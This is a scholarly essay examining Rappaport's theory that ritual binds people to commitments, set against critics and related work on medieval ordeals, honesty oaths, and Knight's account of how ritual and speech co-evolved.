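Laidlaw and Humphrey, who based their theory on a study of temple worship among the Jains of India, doubt that ritual is a way of sending messages. In ordinary life, they argue, we identify an action by the intention in it. A policeman who calls to a skater that "the ice is thin over there" is giving a warning, and a skater who takes it for small talk has misunderstood what the policeman is doing. Similarly, if a Jain woman lifted a small lamp towards a statue in an ordinary setting, only her intentions would decide whether she was lighting up the statue, offering it the lamp or making a point about religious teaching. But if she makes the same gesture in a temple, and is there to perform the rite, she is performing lamp-worship,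 because shared rules already specify what the gesture counts as. Laidlaw and Humphrey call such acts non-intentional because, although the woman knows what she is doing, her intentions do not determine which act it is.

This supports Rappaport on sincerity, since it explains why a private reservation makes no difference to what someone has done. It also exposes a gap in his argument. Laidlaw and Humphrey agree that people who perform a ritual accept the rules that define its acts, and they compare these to the rule for what counts as a serve in tennis. But a tennis player who accepts the rules takes on no duty to be honest after the match. Likewise, the woman in the temple has accepted that lifting the lamp counts as lamp-worship, which is much less than accepting the whole of Jain ethics. Rappaport needs people to accept the order that the ritual expresses, but their conformity alone shows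 only that they accept the rules for performing it. Some rituals close this gap by including the duties in their content. A wedding vow states what the couple must do, and the Maring had a saying about what dancers owed.

In other rituals it may be unclear what the performers have accepted. Laidlaw and Humphrey hold that people attach meanings to rituals in response to them, so the meanings vary and are sometimes absent. Jain doctrine requires worshippers to learn a meaning for each act and to mean it, which suggests that many would otherwise perform the acts without one. Bloch's history of a circumcision ritual among the Merina of Madagascar shows that people used the same ritual at different times to give authority to opposite meanings. An observer who knew only that a man had taken part could not have told which meaning he was accepting.

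The best defence of Rappaport's account is to give up the claim that rituals transmit messages and keep the claim that they commit people. Laidlaw and Humphrey think that his account of commitment can probably stand without his view of ritual as communication. A Maring dancer can come under an obligation without receiving any message from the dance, provided that he and his hosts agree about what dancers owe. On this defence, however, the agreement explains much of what Rappaport had explained by the form of ritual.

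### Ritual as an "as if" world

Seligman and colleagues agree with Rappaport that people who perform a ritual mark their acceptance of a convention, however they feel about it. Their everyday example is the word "please". Parents who ask a child to please feed the dog are not really offering a choice, and they may start shouting if the child refuses. But until then, parents and child all act as if the child could refuse, and they get along better for it. This deceives no one, because everyone understands the convention.

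Seligman and colleagues take this as a model for ritual in general. Participants act as if an orderly world were real, while knowing that it conflicts with the world they live in. The alternative is to demand sincerity, which requires people to show that their acts match their inner states, and nobody can ever produce enough evidence of that. The practical case for ritual is strong, because parents cannot make their children love one another more by asking, but they can get them to say "please".

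The same theory gives a reason to doubt that ritual obligations reach into the rest of life. Seligman and colleagues borrow an example from Jonathan Z. Smith, a historian of religion. Hunters in the far north raised a bear from a cub, treated it as a guest in the village, and killed it only after it had done something they could interpret as consent. When the same hunters went after wild bears, they did not treat them this way and preferred to kill them while they slept. On Smith's interpretation, they performed the ceremony to show how things ought to be, knowing that hunting could not be like that.

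Rappaport could reply that obligations always presuppose a gap between what people do and what they should do. No one would need to accept a rule against murder if no one ever wanted to kill. This reply works well for a marriage or a truce, where people blame anyone who departs from the order they have accepted, but poorly for the bear ceremony if, as seems likely, no one blamed the hunters for what they did in the forest. To find out whether a ritual binds people outside it, an observer has to see how they treat those who depart from the accepted order.

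### Different ideas about speech

Whether people regard an insincere performance as binding may depend on what they think about language. In *Ritual Communication and Linguistic Ideology*, the anthropologist Joel Robbins examined Rappaport's theory in light of research on linguistic ideologies, a community's shared ideas about what speech is and what people can do with it. Rappaport regarded words as unreliable and looked to ritual for messages people could trust. Robbins notes that Rappaport was not the only one to think this way, and quotes a Kabre man from Togo whose remarks suggest a similar view.

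Other people put more trust in the sincere speaker. Robbins, in *God is Nothing but Talk*, studied how the Urapmin of Papua New Guinea encountered a modern linguistic ideology when they became Christians. Many Protestants, for example, hold that a prayer has value only if it comes from the heart, and that set words repeated without feeling are empty. Someone who thinks this way has reason to say that a person who takes part in a ritual without feeling has not accepted it. If so, the binding force Rappaport found in the form of ritual would depend partly on local ideas about speech.

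But even people who prize sincerity seldom excuse someone from a public commitment because he made it insincerely. A Protestant who says he never meant his marriage vows is still married, and a witness who took the oath in bad faith can still go to prison for perjury. God may be able to tell whether a prayer is sincere, but neighbours and judges can't tell what someone privately meant, so they go by the public act.

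This reply preserves the claim that public acts can bind insincere people, but it makes ritual less special. Courts also enforce contracts that people sign in a minute without any ceremony. If a signature can bind as firmly as a wedding, ritual is one of several ways to make a public commitment. Its importance for the origin of trust then depends on whether people could use it before they had writing, courts or reliable promises.

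### From owing to doing

Knowing what someone ought to do only partly helps an ally predict what he will do. Rappaport said plainly that people who accept an order may still violate it. According to Laidlaw and Humphrey, though, he thought that participation made them more likely to comply. It might do so in at least two ways.

The more straightforward one is that breaking a known obligation can have consequences. Suppose a man saves himself 5 units of risk by staying at home when his neighbours go to war. If he never danced at their festival, they have no agreed complaint against him and he loses nothing. If he did dance, they may refuse to help in his own wars, and he would lose 8 units. If the chance of their refusing is *p*, he does better to fight only if 8*p* is greater than 5, so *p* must be above 62.5 per cent. At even odds he expects to lose 4 units by staying at home, less than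 the 5 he saves, so he breaks his pledge.

The dance makes it clear whom to blame and for what, but the neighbours still have to punish the offender. Ritual and punishment may therefore depend on each other. Neighbours will find it hard to punish a man together if they disagree about what he owed, and if they never punish anyone, he has little reason to care what he owed unless his conscience troubles him.

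Repeating rituals might also change behaviour. Seligman and colleagues describe early Confucian writers who thought that people trained their responses by performing rituals, and so learned to act well in situations that no ritual covered. A child who has said "thank you" hundreds of times may learn to express gratitude where the phrase would be inadequate. Rappaport similarly suggested that frequent rituals, such as the Mass and eight other services that cloistered Catholic clergy take part in every day, might ingrain demanding rules so deeply that they seem natural. He admitted that he lacked sufficient evidence. The idea could not explain much about the Maring, whose community-wide rituals were very rare.

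Both effects are limited to what the ritual covers. Dancing obliged a Maring man to help his hosts in war, but not to tell them truthfully where he had seen wild pigs. To take on that obligation, he would have to accept an order that included a rule against lying, or swear that this particular statement was true. Rappaport thought that religions made both possible, because commandments and oaths drew authority from the sanctity of a few unquestionable statements.

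## How sacred statements are meant to support ordinary ones

In the Shema, the central declaration of Jewish faith, worshippers recite "Hear, O Israel, the Lord our God, the Lord is One." No observation could confirm or refute this. Rappaport called such a statement an ultimate sacred postulate. Another of his examples is the Muslim creed that there is no god but God and that Muhammad is his prophet. He defined sanctity as the unquestionable standing that congregations give to statements that nobody can verify or falsify.

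Rappaport treats sanctity as a property of what people say, not of what they are talking about. When Christians declare at Mass that Jesus is divine, their declaration is sacred in this sense, and he left aside whether it is true. An atheist can therefore agree with him that the Shema is sacred.

Most religious statements have a lower standing than a creed. Rappaport contrasted the Shema with the 613 commandments of the Torah, which he called "merely sanctified" by their association with it. Commandments are about conduct, so neighbours can see whether someone keeps them. He thought statements become more specific and easier to change the further they are from the creed. A community can revise its rules about what counts as work on the Sabbath and still recite the same Shema.

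### Why nobody questions the creed

Rappaport traced this unquestionable standing to three features of ritual. One is acceptance. By performing a ritual, people publicly accept the order it expresses, and he thought this included agreeing not to question it. Such an agreement could discourage worshippers from denying the creed aloud but could not stop them from doubting it in private.

Another is that the words hardly change. Here Rappaport drew on information theory, the mathematical study of communication, in which a message is informative to the extent that it reduces the receiver's uncertainty. If the receiver gave a message probability *p* beforehand, it carries −log₂ *p* bits of information. Someone who knows a fixed liturgy by heart knows what the next words will be, so *p* is 1 and the words carry −log₂(1) = 0 bits.

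A person's decision to attend can still be informative. If his neighbours thought he was as likely to stay away as to come, his arrival gives them −log₂(½) = 1 bit of information. In a village where 95 per cent of people attend, each arrival gives only about 0.07 bits, while an absence gives about 4.3.

Rappaport took from the anthropologist Anthony Wallace the idea that the meaning of a message without information is certainty. But worshippers reciting a fixed liturgy are certain only about which words come next. A child who knows the nursery rhyme is just as sure that the line about the cow jumping over the moon is coming, but doesn't believe that cows do this. The liturgy's lack of information therefore isn't evidence that it makes people certain about God. It may still do so, because people who have heard a statement in only one form, from everyone they know, may find it hard to imagine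 denying it.

The remaining feature is overwhelming experience. Long or intense rituals can produce a sense of awe that Rappaport called numinous, and people who feel it find it undeniable. He argued that when an undeniable experience supports an unfalsifiable statement, the statement comes to seem unquestionable. A woman overcome while chanting the Shema can still doubt whether God caused her feelings, even though she cannot doubt that she has them. A worshipper of Marduk in Babylon might have felt the same awe. Awe may strengthen people's attachment to the creed they already recite, but it gives them no reason to prefer that creed to another.

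Rappaport could accept much of this. He called sacred truths "fabrications" and held that they are true because people accept them, much as "cat" means cat because English speakers use the word that way.

### From the creed to the king and the witness

Rappaport argued that statements about everyday matters get their sanctity from the creed. In Catholic kingdoms, the congregation accepted God's divinity at Mass. A coronation depended on the Mass, because the clergy crowned the king in that God's name. They also anointed his hands, which was believed to let his touch cure scrofula, a disease that causes swellings in the neck. Anyone who rejected the Mass would have had no reason to think that a coronation made someone king, or that the king's touch would help.

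Oaths, testimony and moral rules are supposed to draw on the creed in the same way. The rules include commands to be honest and charitable and bans on murder, incest and lying. Rappaport did not expect these to make everyone truthful. He thought lying could not be eliminated, and probably should not be.

In *Sanctification* (1999), another chapter of his last book, Rappaport argues that ritual passes on sanctity more effectively than theology does. People accept a rule as binding by performing a ritual that includes it, not merely by being persuaded that a scholar has correctly derived it from a sacred text. He adds that promises and testimony need a ritual form to mark them as such. A man who says "I'll be there when you fight" may be making a promise, making a prediction or just being polite. If he swears to it in a set form, he can't claim later that he was only guessing. This benefit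 would remain even if nobody involved believed in God.

### The missing logical step

Suppose the woman who saw the bison swears by the one God that they are over the hill. If "God is one" implied that the bison were there, hunters who found none would have disproved the creed. No observation can disprove it, so it cannot imply anything about bison.

Nor can it make the bison more likely. If they were likelier to be there with the creed true than with it false, an empty valley would be some evidence against the creed. For a creed *S* that no observation can count for or against, and any checkable statement *E*,

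*P*(*E* | *S*) = *P*(*E* | not *S*),

and someone who becomes convinced of *S* has no reason to change their mind about *E*.

A king is roughly whoever people accept as king, so Charles can rule if people accept that God crowned him. But a report that there are bison in the valley doesn't become true because hunters accept it. A creed can support factual reports like this only by affecting the people who make them. A speaker may tell the truth because she fears God, feels bound by her oath, or is unwilling to cheat people who share her faith.

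Fear could be very effective. Suppose a lie would gain her 5 units and she thinks God might punish it with a loss of 100. If she puts the chance of punishment above 5 per cent, she does better to tell the truth, even if no human being could ever catch her. However, this depends on her believing that God punishes false oaths, and experience can more easily cast doubt on that belief than on the Shema. People may notice that some perjurers prosper, though they can reply that the punishment comes after death. The listeners also need to know that she holds this belief.

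Medieval European courts let some defendants clear themselves by swearing that they were innocent, sometimes with a required number of "oath helpers" to support them. But the courts refused oaths from unfree people, foreigners, known perjurers and people of bad reputation, as the American economist Peter Leeson (2012) describes in *Ordeals*. A foreign Christian presumably feared God as much as a local one did, so fear alone probably doesn't explain why courts excluded foreigners. They seem to have wanted swearers whose standing in the community they already knew, which suggests that membership and reputation gave the oath much of its value.

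### Trial by hot iron

When neither witnesses nor oaths could settle a case, courts from the ninth to the thirteenth century often used an ordeal. The defendant might have to pull a ring out of boiling water or carry a red-hot iron nine paces. A priest then sealed up his hand and inspected it three days later. People believed that God would protect only the innocent from burns.

Leeson argues that belief in God's judgment made ordeals an accurate way to identify the guilty. He imagines a farmer who accuses his neighbour Frithogar of stealing an animal. If Frithogar is guilty and holds this belief, he expects the water to scald him and the court to fine him, so he confesses or settles. If he is innocent, he expects a miracle to keep the water from scalding him, so he agrees to the ordeal. The priest can infer from this choice that Frithogar is innocent, and arranges for him to pass.

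The priest had plenty of opportunity to influence the result. Under the rules for the hot iron, only he and the defendant could be in the church while the iron was first heating. The onlookers later stood along the walls at some distance. He could let the iron cool during a long final prayer, sprinkle the defendant's hand generously with holy water, and judge for himself whether the wound was clean.

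If everyone passed, though, sceptical criminals would start to volunteer. Leeson's answer is that priests had to fail some people. Suppose failing costs a defendant 10 units and settling costs 4. A defendant thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that God really decides, and a 70 per cent chance that the priest does, failing a share *r* of those who come before him. If he is guilty, he expects to lose

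0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 10*r* = 3 + 7*r*

by going through with it, so he settles if *r* is above about 14 per cent. If he is innocent, he expects to lose only 7*r*, and he goes ahead as long as *r* is below about 57 per cent. Any failure rate between the two separates the innocent from the guilty. If his belief falls to 10 per cent, the rate has to be between 33 and 44 per cent. If he has no belief at all, guilt makes no difference to what he expects and no rate will work.

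The best figures come from a register of hot-iron ordeals held between 1208 and 1235 at Várad, Hungary (now Oradea, Romania). Of 308 cases, 100 ended early, 75 by settlement and 25 because the accuser withdrew. In the other 208, 130 defendants passed (62.5 per cent) and 78 failed. English records from 1194 to 1219 give the results of only 19 ordeals, most of them by cold water, and 17 of the defendants passed.

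So many people could hardly have carried red-hot iron unharmed, and Leeson reasonably concludes that priests were interfering. Whether they were sparing the innocent is less clear. Merciful priests who cooled the iron for everyone, or for defendants they liked, could have produced similar figures. Leeson points out that Charlemagne's laws let Jews answer accusations with witnesses and an oath instead of an ordeal. Leeson's theory predicts this, since the ordeal could not frighten people who did not believe in it. But Christian authorities had another reason to exempt Jews, because the ordeal was part of a Mass.

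His theory also implies that, if the guilty had already settled, most of the 78 people who failed at Várad were innocent, and the priests condemned them so that the guilty would stay away. Some guilty defendants may have misjudged their chances, and priests may have identified them during the days of prayer before the ordeal, but nobody can now tell how many.

The belief behind ordeals was also easier to refute than a creed. In one case, a man failed his ordeal for murder and was hanged, and a few weeks later his supposed victim came home. Leeson thinks such cases were rare because courts used ordeals only where other evidence was scarce.

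Medieval ordeals give some support to Rappaport's idea that sanctity flows from the creed. A coin toss would have been easier than an ordeal, but medieval Christians had no reason to think that God would reveal guilt through coins. They did have the biblical story of three young men whom God saved from a furnace, and priests reminded defendants of it in their prayers. The practice collapsed when senior churchmen denied that ordeals had any basis in scripture.

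### Oaths without God

Oaths can also affect people who expect no divine punishment. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues tested this in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). They recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play an online game for real money. Players earned income from a sorting task and reported it themselves. The researchers took 35 per cent of reported income as a tax for the Red Cross, so players could keep more by reporting less.

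One group of 953 players took no oath. The others each took one of 21 oaths, with about a thousand players per oath, either by ticking a box or by typing out the words. Researchers on the project had proposed 98 ideas and voted for the 20 they thought most promising, to which they added a plain oath for comparison. The preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), gives the results for every wording. Some of them were:

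| Oath | Average share of income reported | Players who under-reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Plain promise of "honest information in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Promise of honesty about final income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| Plain promise, plus a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Plain promise, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
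| Plain promise, "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Ten of the 21 oaths reliably raised the average share of income reported, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points compared with no oath. The most effective oath named the income that players were about to report and cut the tax lost from 21.9 to 11.6 per cent. Other successful wordings defined dishonesty, described the harm to the Red Cross or stated that most people approve of honest reporting. Oaths that appealed to honour, trust, empathy or the player's good character had no credible effect.

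The ranking is less certain than the table suggests. After Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 20 special wordings was reliably better than the plain oath. The expert collaborators also failed to predict the order, with a correlation of only 0.07 between their predictions and the results.

Still, the results fit Rappaport's point that a set form makes clear what someone is committing to. A player who has promised honesty "in this study" can tell himself that a little rounding down doesn't count, which is harder if he has just promised to report his final income honestly. But no group read the same information without making a promise, so some of the improvement may have come from learning or remembering the rule rather than from a sense of obligation.

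The weak results for trust and honour reveal little about shared identity, because the players were anonymous and had nobody's trust to win. Aarhus University's *A promise is not just a promise*, a summary of the trial, suggests that appeals to trust may work better in groups with stronger bonds. None of the oaths mentioned God, and nobody swore in front of a congregation, so the trial measured the effect of promises but left out almost everything that interested Rappaport.

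The remaining promise had a modest but useful effect. In the earlier example, a listener should act on reports only if at least 80 per cent of them are true. About 69 per cent of players reported honestly without an oath, compared with about 81 per cent with the most effective one. A promise can apparently raise a fairly honest population above such a threshold, but it would do little for one in which 70 per cent of people lie.

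### When sacred statements serve rulers

If Leeson is right, priests deceived defendants to reach fair verdicts. A corrupt priest could have used the same trick to sell verdicts. Leeson thinks the owners of the bishoprics limited this because their revenues fell when crime rose. The creed offered no protection, because believers could not easily tell an honest priest's miracle from a dishonest one's.

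Rappaport saw a wider danger of this kind, which is that people who agree not to question a creed may also stop questioning whatever rests on it. When a king rules because God crowned him, a subject who objects to the king's taxes can seem to be objecting to God. Rappaport wrote that when a religion promises heaven but delivers oppression, its ultimate truths become false, and he called them "diabolical" lies. He had defined these truths as impossible to falsify, so presumably he did not mean that anyone had found evidence against them. In his view they are true because people accept them as the foundation of their common life, and they could lose that kind of truth if rulers used them against the people who had accepted them.

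He thought this abuse had become more common as societies grew more complex. He also noted that religion has inspired resistance to oppression, as in liberation theology, a Christian movement that takes the side of the poor. A creed as general as "the Lord is One" implies nothing about any particular tax or king, so rebels can appeal to it too.

The American anthropologist Lee Cronk gave manipulation a larger role. Following Dawkins and Krebs, he treated signals, including moral talk, as attempts to influence others for the sender's benefit. He proposed that the loudest and most elaborate religious moralising would come from speakers trying to get listeners to act in ways that benefit the speakers and may harm the listeners.

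Rappaport objected that in ritual the main audience for a message is the people performing it, so there is often no separate manipulator. He added that missionaries usually believe they are saving souls, so even if they do terrible harm, they are tragically wrong rather than deceitful. His best argument was that hunter-gatherers, who have no elites, also have ideals that lead people to act against their own material interests, so rulers cannot have been the source of such ideals everywhere.

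In *The Use of Moralistic Statements in Social Manipulation*, Cronk (1994) replied that Rappaport had confused manipulation with deceit. A sincere, truthful speaker can still try to steer other people for his own benefit. This answers the point about missionaries, because their sincerity does not show who gains from a conversion. Cronk also said he disagreed little with Rappaport about ritual. He had been writing about how elites and colonial powers use religion for social control, not about how religion began or how it holds fairly equal communities together.

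The two therefore disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that rulers exploit religion, and Cronk's argument does not settle whether ritual first created trust in small groups without rulers. But manipulation may have occurred in those groups too. Rappaport himself accepted that Aboriginal Australian men dominated women and that religion sanctified this. He denied that cleverer people preached selflessness and left duller ones to practise it, arguing that only men who had gone through painful initiations gained prestige, knowledge and access to women. Yet older men, initiated long before, could still gain by controlling when younger men were initiated and what they received in return.

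## Knight on costly ritual and cheap speech evolving together

Rappaport called sacred truths fabrications that become true when people accept them. Knight agrees that human societies rest on shared fabrications, but he asks how any ape could have come to put up with them. In the paper that contains his chimpanzee thought experiment, he suggests that they began as deceptions that groups practised on outsiders. Costly ritual and cheap speech then evolved together, ritual for use against outsiders and speech for use among insiders. His argument has five steps:

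1. Apes deceive one another singly and for selfish gain. Other apes resist, so no false signal ever becomes common property.
2. Humans also deceive in groups. A group that keeps up a falsehood together can elaborate it and pass it on. In this way it sustains communal fictions, which are things such as gods, totems and promises that exist only because a group jointly treats them as real.
3. Groups aimed their first displays of this kind at outsiders, who had every reason to resist. The displays therefore had to be loud, repetitive and costly.
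4. The performers had no reason to resist the display among themselves, so they could shorten parts of it into quick, cheap signs.
5. Members could believe one another's cheap signs because everyone who used them had paid the costs of belonging.

On Knight's account, humans went on deceiving, but did so together and at the expense of outsiders, so they did not have to become especially honest.

### Lying alone and pretending together

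In one incident that Knight cites, a female gorilla noticed a half-hidden clump of edible vine. She stopped as if to groom herself, and ate the vine when the others had moved on. Her companions gained nothing from the trick, so they had no reason to help her sustain it. It worked only because grooming does not look like a message. Primates rely most on cues that seem unintentional, and words are obviously intentional, so apes should find them the least believable signals.

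A human group may keep up a falsehood for generations. The Dorze of southern Ethiopia told the anthropologist Dan Sperber that the local leopards were devout Christians. Sperber came to classify such statements as symbolic because they were so plainly false. Knight compares them to a game in which children pretend a pencil is an aeroplane. A second child can join in without being fooled, but one who insists that it is only a pencil spoils the game. Knight adds that a community most trusts the fictions that represent the community itself, though outsiders may see them as transparent lies.

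Knight's term "collective deception" is too broad here, because it covers both shared pretence and misleading an enemy. The children's game deceives nobody, and neither does a football match, which the archaeologist Philip Chase lists with gods and promises among the things people invented that exist only in the symbolic realm. Knight connects the two activities through displays that a group performs in front of outsiders. His main example is a dance in which Kalahari women act as antelopes before an audience of men. But he accepts that the men cannot literally believe the women are antelopes. They understand that the women are refusing them and mean it. If so, the dance works as a show of determination, and the theory needs groups that pretend together and defy outsiders together, but may not need them to deceive anyone.

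### How a dance becomes a word

To see how a display could turn into a word, suppose a group performs a bison dance to impress its neighbours. The neighbours are hard to impress, so the dancers wear horns and stamp and bellow for an hour. Back in camp, one of the dancers wants to make her companions think of bison. They all know the dance and have no reason to resist the idea, so she only has to put her fists to her forehead and grunt. After some years the grunt alone is enough. Only habit now connects the sound with bison, so a visitor who has never seen the dance cannot guess what the grunt means. It has become a conventional signal without anyone proposing it.

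Knight thinks this shortening happens automatically wherever listeners trust signallers enough, as Krebs and Dawkins's idea of conspiratorial whispering would suggest. He later returned to play as a source of language in *Play as Precursor of Phonology and Syntax* (Knight, 2000). Infant chimpanzees show a hint of the same shortening in their "nursing poke", a gesture that has begun to turn into a conventional shorthand. In *Language co-evolved with the rule of law*, Knight (2007) accepts that such shorthands may appear where mutual trust is high. Apes have not developed anything like a vocabulary, which he attributes to the lack of trust beyond such relationships.

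He also tries to explain why people came to rely on the voice. Mime is slow, and an enemy who is watching can understand it without having learned it. A group can hide its meaning by using arbitrary sounds and changing them often. This is a good reason to use conventional signals, but it gives little reason to prefer the voice, since arbitrary hand signs would hide the meaning just as well. Hearing people who have never learned a deaf community's sign language, for example, cannot follow it. The voice has other advantages, such as working in the dark and leaving the hands free, but these are unrelated to ritual.

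In Knight's 1998 timetable, the change began about 130,000 years ago. Before that, people had some shorthand signs for food and predators, but their alliances overlapped, and an ally could later become a rival. They therefore kept combining these signs with emotional gestures that were hard to fake. Purely conventional speech could not develop until people belonged to stable groups with clear boundaries.

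### What follows from patient listeners

Knight argues that distrust held back all the distinctive features of language, and that they emerged together once listeners trusted speakers, whereas most theories explain each feature separately. He imagines a speaker whose listeners demand proof of every sound as she makes it. They would stop her before she finished a word, because a single syllable means nothing and so cannot be true. She could not tell a story, because its events would be over and she could not prove them on the spot. She could not use a metaphor such as calling her brother a lion, because it is literally false.

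In Knight's account, displaced reference, or talk about absent things, begins when members use a piece of the dance among themselves. The grunt refers to the bison of the dance, which exists only in the members' shared imagination, so they can use the grunt whether or not real bison are nearby. His real example comes from the Zu/'hoäsi, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari. When hunting eland, a large antelope, they refer to it by a respectful term that literally means "dance". The term's associations include fatness, fertility and menstruation, which nobody could discover by looking at an eland. This shows that ritual can shape what a word means, but it is harder to see what ritual would have contributed to words for stones or for left and right.

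Reporting a real bison differs from referring to an imaginary one. Listeners who want to go hunting need to know where the animals are and whether they are there now. Knight thinks people developed markers of time, place and role to meet this need. Apes do not need such markers because an ape that hears a call can look around and see what the call is about.

He explains metaphor in a similar way. Taken literally, "my brother is a lion" is false, and a suspicious listener would reject it as a lie. A trusting one assumes that the speaker is cooperating and works out that the brother is brave. Metaphors lose their freshness with use, and Knight cites linguistic research which found that grammatical markers often began as metaphors that became routine in this way. In English, "going to" once described only travel, but it now also marks the future, as in "it is going to rain." Knight goes further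 and claims that every prefix, suffix and other meaningful unit began as an imaginative fiction. The evidence cannot show this, because linguists can trace the history of only some units, and none of them back to the first languages.

Word order and sentence structure come from conversation. A display aimed at outsiders goes one way and repeats the same message, but insiders question and contradict one another. If a grunt could mean either the bison or the bison dance, listeners will ask for another sign to narrow it down, and then another. Speakers learn to build sequences in which each sign matters mainly for what it adds to the whole. In mime, people could already put one pretence inside another, for example by playing a hunter who pretends to be a bison. Knight suggests that when they gave up mime, they had to express this nesting in a line of sounds. His explanation therefore doesn't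 require a sudden mutation that rewired the brain for grammar, which the linguist Derek Bickerton proposed at the time.

Knight's derivation makes few assumptions, but it explains better why these features could spread than where they came from. Bees in a hive trust one another's signals but have no metaphors, and chimpanzees have no words despite having many of the mental abilities that Knight's account requires. Knight can reply that language needs both trust and these abilities, and that trust came last. That is reasonable, but it makes much of the explanation depend on abilities that ritual did not create.

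### Three bison over the hill

Knight gives the example of a statement with no obvious link to ritual, "There are three bison over the hill." If listeners doubt it, the speaker can swear to it by the Great Spirit, and may take a knife and draw blood. If they do not need such a costly demonstration, the speaker can shorten the oath or leave it out. But Knight argues that the speaker must then already have gone through the costly rituals required to reach a position where listeners accept a bare statement.

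The blood can be evidence of bison. Suppose a woman's report sends the hunters over the hill. If the bison are there, her share of the meat is worth 5 units to her. If they are not, she gains only 1 unit, from having the berries near the camp to herself while the hunters are away. Cutting her arm loses her 2 units. After the cut, she is 3 units ahead if her report is true and 1 behind if it is false, so she will cut herself only if she has seen bison. But if a lie would gain her 4 units, she would still be 2 ahead after the cut, so the blood would no longer be evidence of bison. The oath can deter lies that gain her this much only if she fears the Great Spirit.

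If she made ten reports a month and backed each with a cut, she would also lose 240 units a year, compared with a single loss of 6 units for the ordeal in the earlier example. Members of a group can say far more when they can rely on standing instead of cuts.

However, standing is a different kind of evidence. The woman cut herself because of what she had seen that day, but she was initiated years before there were any bison to report, so her initiation cannot show that this report is true. The report is now supported by the group's power to take away her standing. Knight sees this and remarks that since authority can be withdrawn at any time, only an incompetent schemer would be tempted to lie. This is a form of punishing liars, which Lachmann and colleagues had proposed as a guarantee of honesty without any ritual. In Knight's version, initiation adds a valuable membership for the liar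 to lose, though only observation can show whether that keeps members honest.

Knight compares words to paper money and ritual to the gold that backs it. The comparison holds as long as a doubtful listener can still ask for the ritual blood, as the holder of a banknote could once ask for gold. When nobody can ask any more, words resemble modern money, which people accept because they expect others to accept it.

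### Where Knight and Rappaport part

Knight cites Rappaport when he writes that ritual is visibly costly and so carries its own proof, since in principle it cannot deceive. But Rappaport attributed the guarantee to the obligation that the public act creates, not to its cost. Knight kept Rappaport's conclusion but based it on cost, which is closer to Zahavi's argument.

Rappaport and Knight differ over rituals that demand little. A Maring man made hardly any effort when he took hold of the rumbim as it was planted, but for Rappaport the gesture bound him to the group and its debts as firmly as a month's fast would have. On Knight's reasoning, the gesture shows very little commitment, and more demanding rituals are in principle better because they show more. Ritual as Knight describes it at least gives onlookers some evidence of what a man is likely to do, whereas on Rappaport's account they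 learn what he owes.

Knight and Rappaport would also disagree about a known liar who says "I promise". According to Austin, on whom Rappaport relied, a person who promises in bad faith has still promised. Knight argues that a known liar has not promised at all. He draws on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who thought that a group delegates to its speakers the power their words have, so a speaker without the group's backing only makes sounds. Strangely, this would let a man escape every obligation by breaking enough promises. It seems more accurate to say that he has promised but nobody relies on it. But Knight is right about more formal acts such as oaths, which some medieval courts did not let known perjurers swear.

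Rappaport and Knight also differ about the audience for ritual. Rappaport thought that the performers were the main audience for their own ritual. In Knight's account, performers face outsiders whom they want to impress and exploit, and he writes that people are on speaking terms only with those who share their gods. The Maring are a difficult case for him because visitors from other groups danced at the *kaiko* to pledge help to their hosts, which created obligations between groups. Knight expects solidarity to spread across the landscape as people come to treat distant allies as brothers and sisters. This would cover the Maring, but it makes the boundary between insiders and outsiders much less sharp than his argument about whispering requires.

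### From ritual to the rule of law

Nine years later, Knight put less weight on the cost of ritual and more on rules. He argued that people can use language only if they live under what he called the rule of law, meaning rules that rest on consent and bind everyone in the community. Hunter-gatherers have no police or courts, but he considered them at least as law-abiding as people who have them.

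Knight illustrates the need for rules with two captive chimpanzees, Booee and Bruno, whom American researchers taught to sign for food in the 1970s. When one had fruit, the other would sign "gimme fruit", and the first would run off with the fruit. Knight concludes that the animals had the intelligence for signs but not a society in which signs were worth learning. That fits what happened, but the chimpanzee with the fruit ran off because he didn't want to share, not because he distrusted the other. He seems to have understood the request and had no reason to doubt that it was sincere. Signals that take little effort may therefore need listeners who are generous as well as trusting.

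Knight's favourite comparison is with chess. A player may suspect the opponent's plans but can be sure which piece the opponent has moved, because only moves made openly on the board count. All moves take about the same effort, and none needs extra effort to be valid. He thinks speech acts work in the same way. This is true of promises, because people make a promise by saying "I promise" in the right setting. Reports fit less well. If someone says there are bison over the hill, her listeners can be sure that she said it, but the bison may not be there.

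Knight's other comparison, with city traffic, works better for reports. While the traffic lights work, drivers can communicate by switching on a small indicator lamp. When the lights fail and nobody gives way, indicators become useless and drivers have to push forward with the whole vehicle. Knight suggests that chimpanzees are always like these drivers, because their calls are bound up with their bodies and emotions. A driver can indicate left and turn right, so others can trust an indicator only where drivers generally keep to the rules.

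Ritual still has a role in the paper, where Knight writes that a person's words "carry weight" only after that person has gone through the relevant rite of passage. He also still treats the handicap principle as the general explanation of animal signals. The later proof by Számadó and colleagues means the principle can no longer support his argument, but the new argument hardly depends on it. If a community reliably enforces its rules, its rites can bind people without being costly, as Rappaport believed.

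Enforcement brings back the question of why anyone would bother to punish offenders. Someone could punish those who don't punish, but that takes effort too. Knight criticises other theorists for starting from groups that already have a morality. His own answer is that mothers with large-brained, demanding infants had a strong shared interest in punishing uncooperative men.

### Animals as the first victims

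Knight's 1998 argument left a problem unsolved. Apes have little control over their calls, and Knight thought human ancestors gained more by practising deception. But if many of them were skilled vocal deceivers, listeners should have ignored voices. Knight later worked on this problem with Jerome Lewis, an anthropologist who did fieldwork with the Bayaka, hunter-gatherers of the Congo forests. In *Wild Voices*, Knight and Lewis (2017) suggest that humans first used their voices to deceive other animals.

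In this scenario, early humans had poor weapons and kept predators away by making a wider range of sounds, which led to singing in chorus, mainly by women. Men who hunted and scavenged learned to imitate animal calls. A hunter who lured an antelope by imitating its call deceived the antelope, and his companions shared the meat. People could therefore get better at faking sounds without giving their companions a reason to stop listening.

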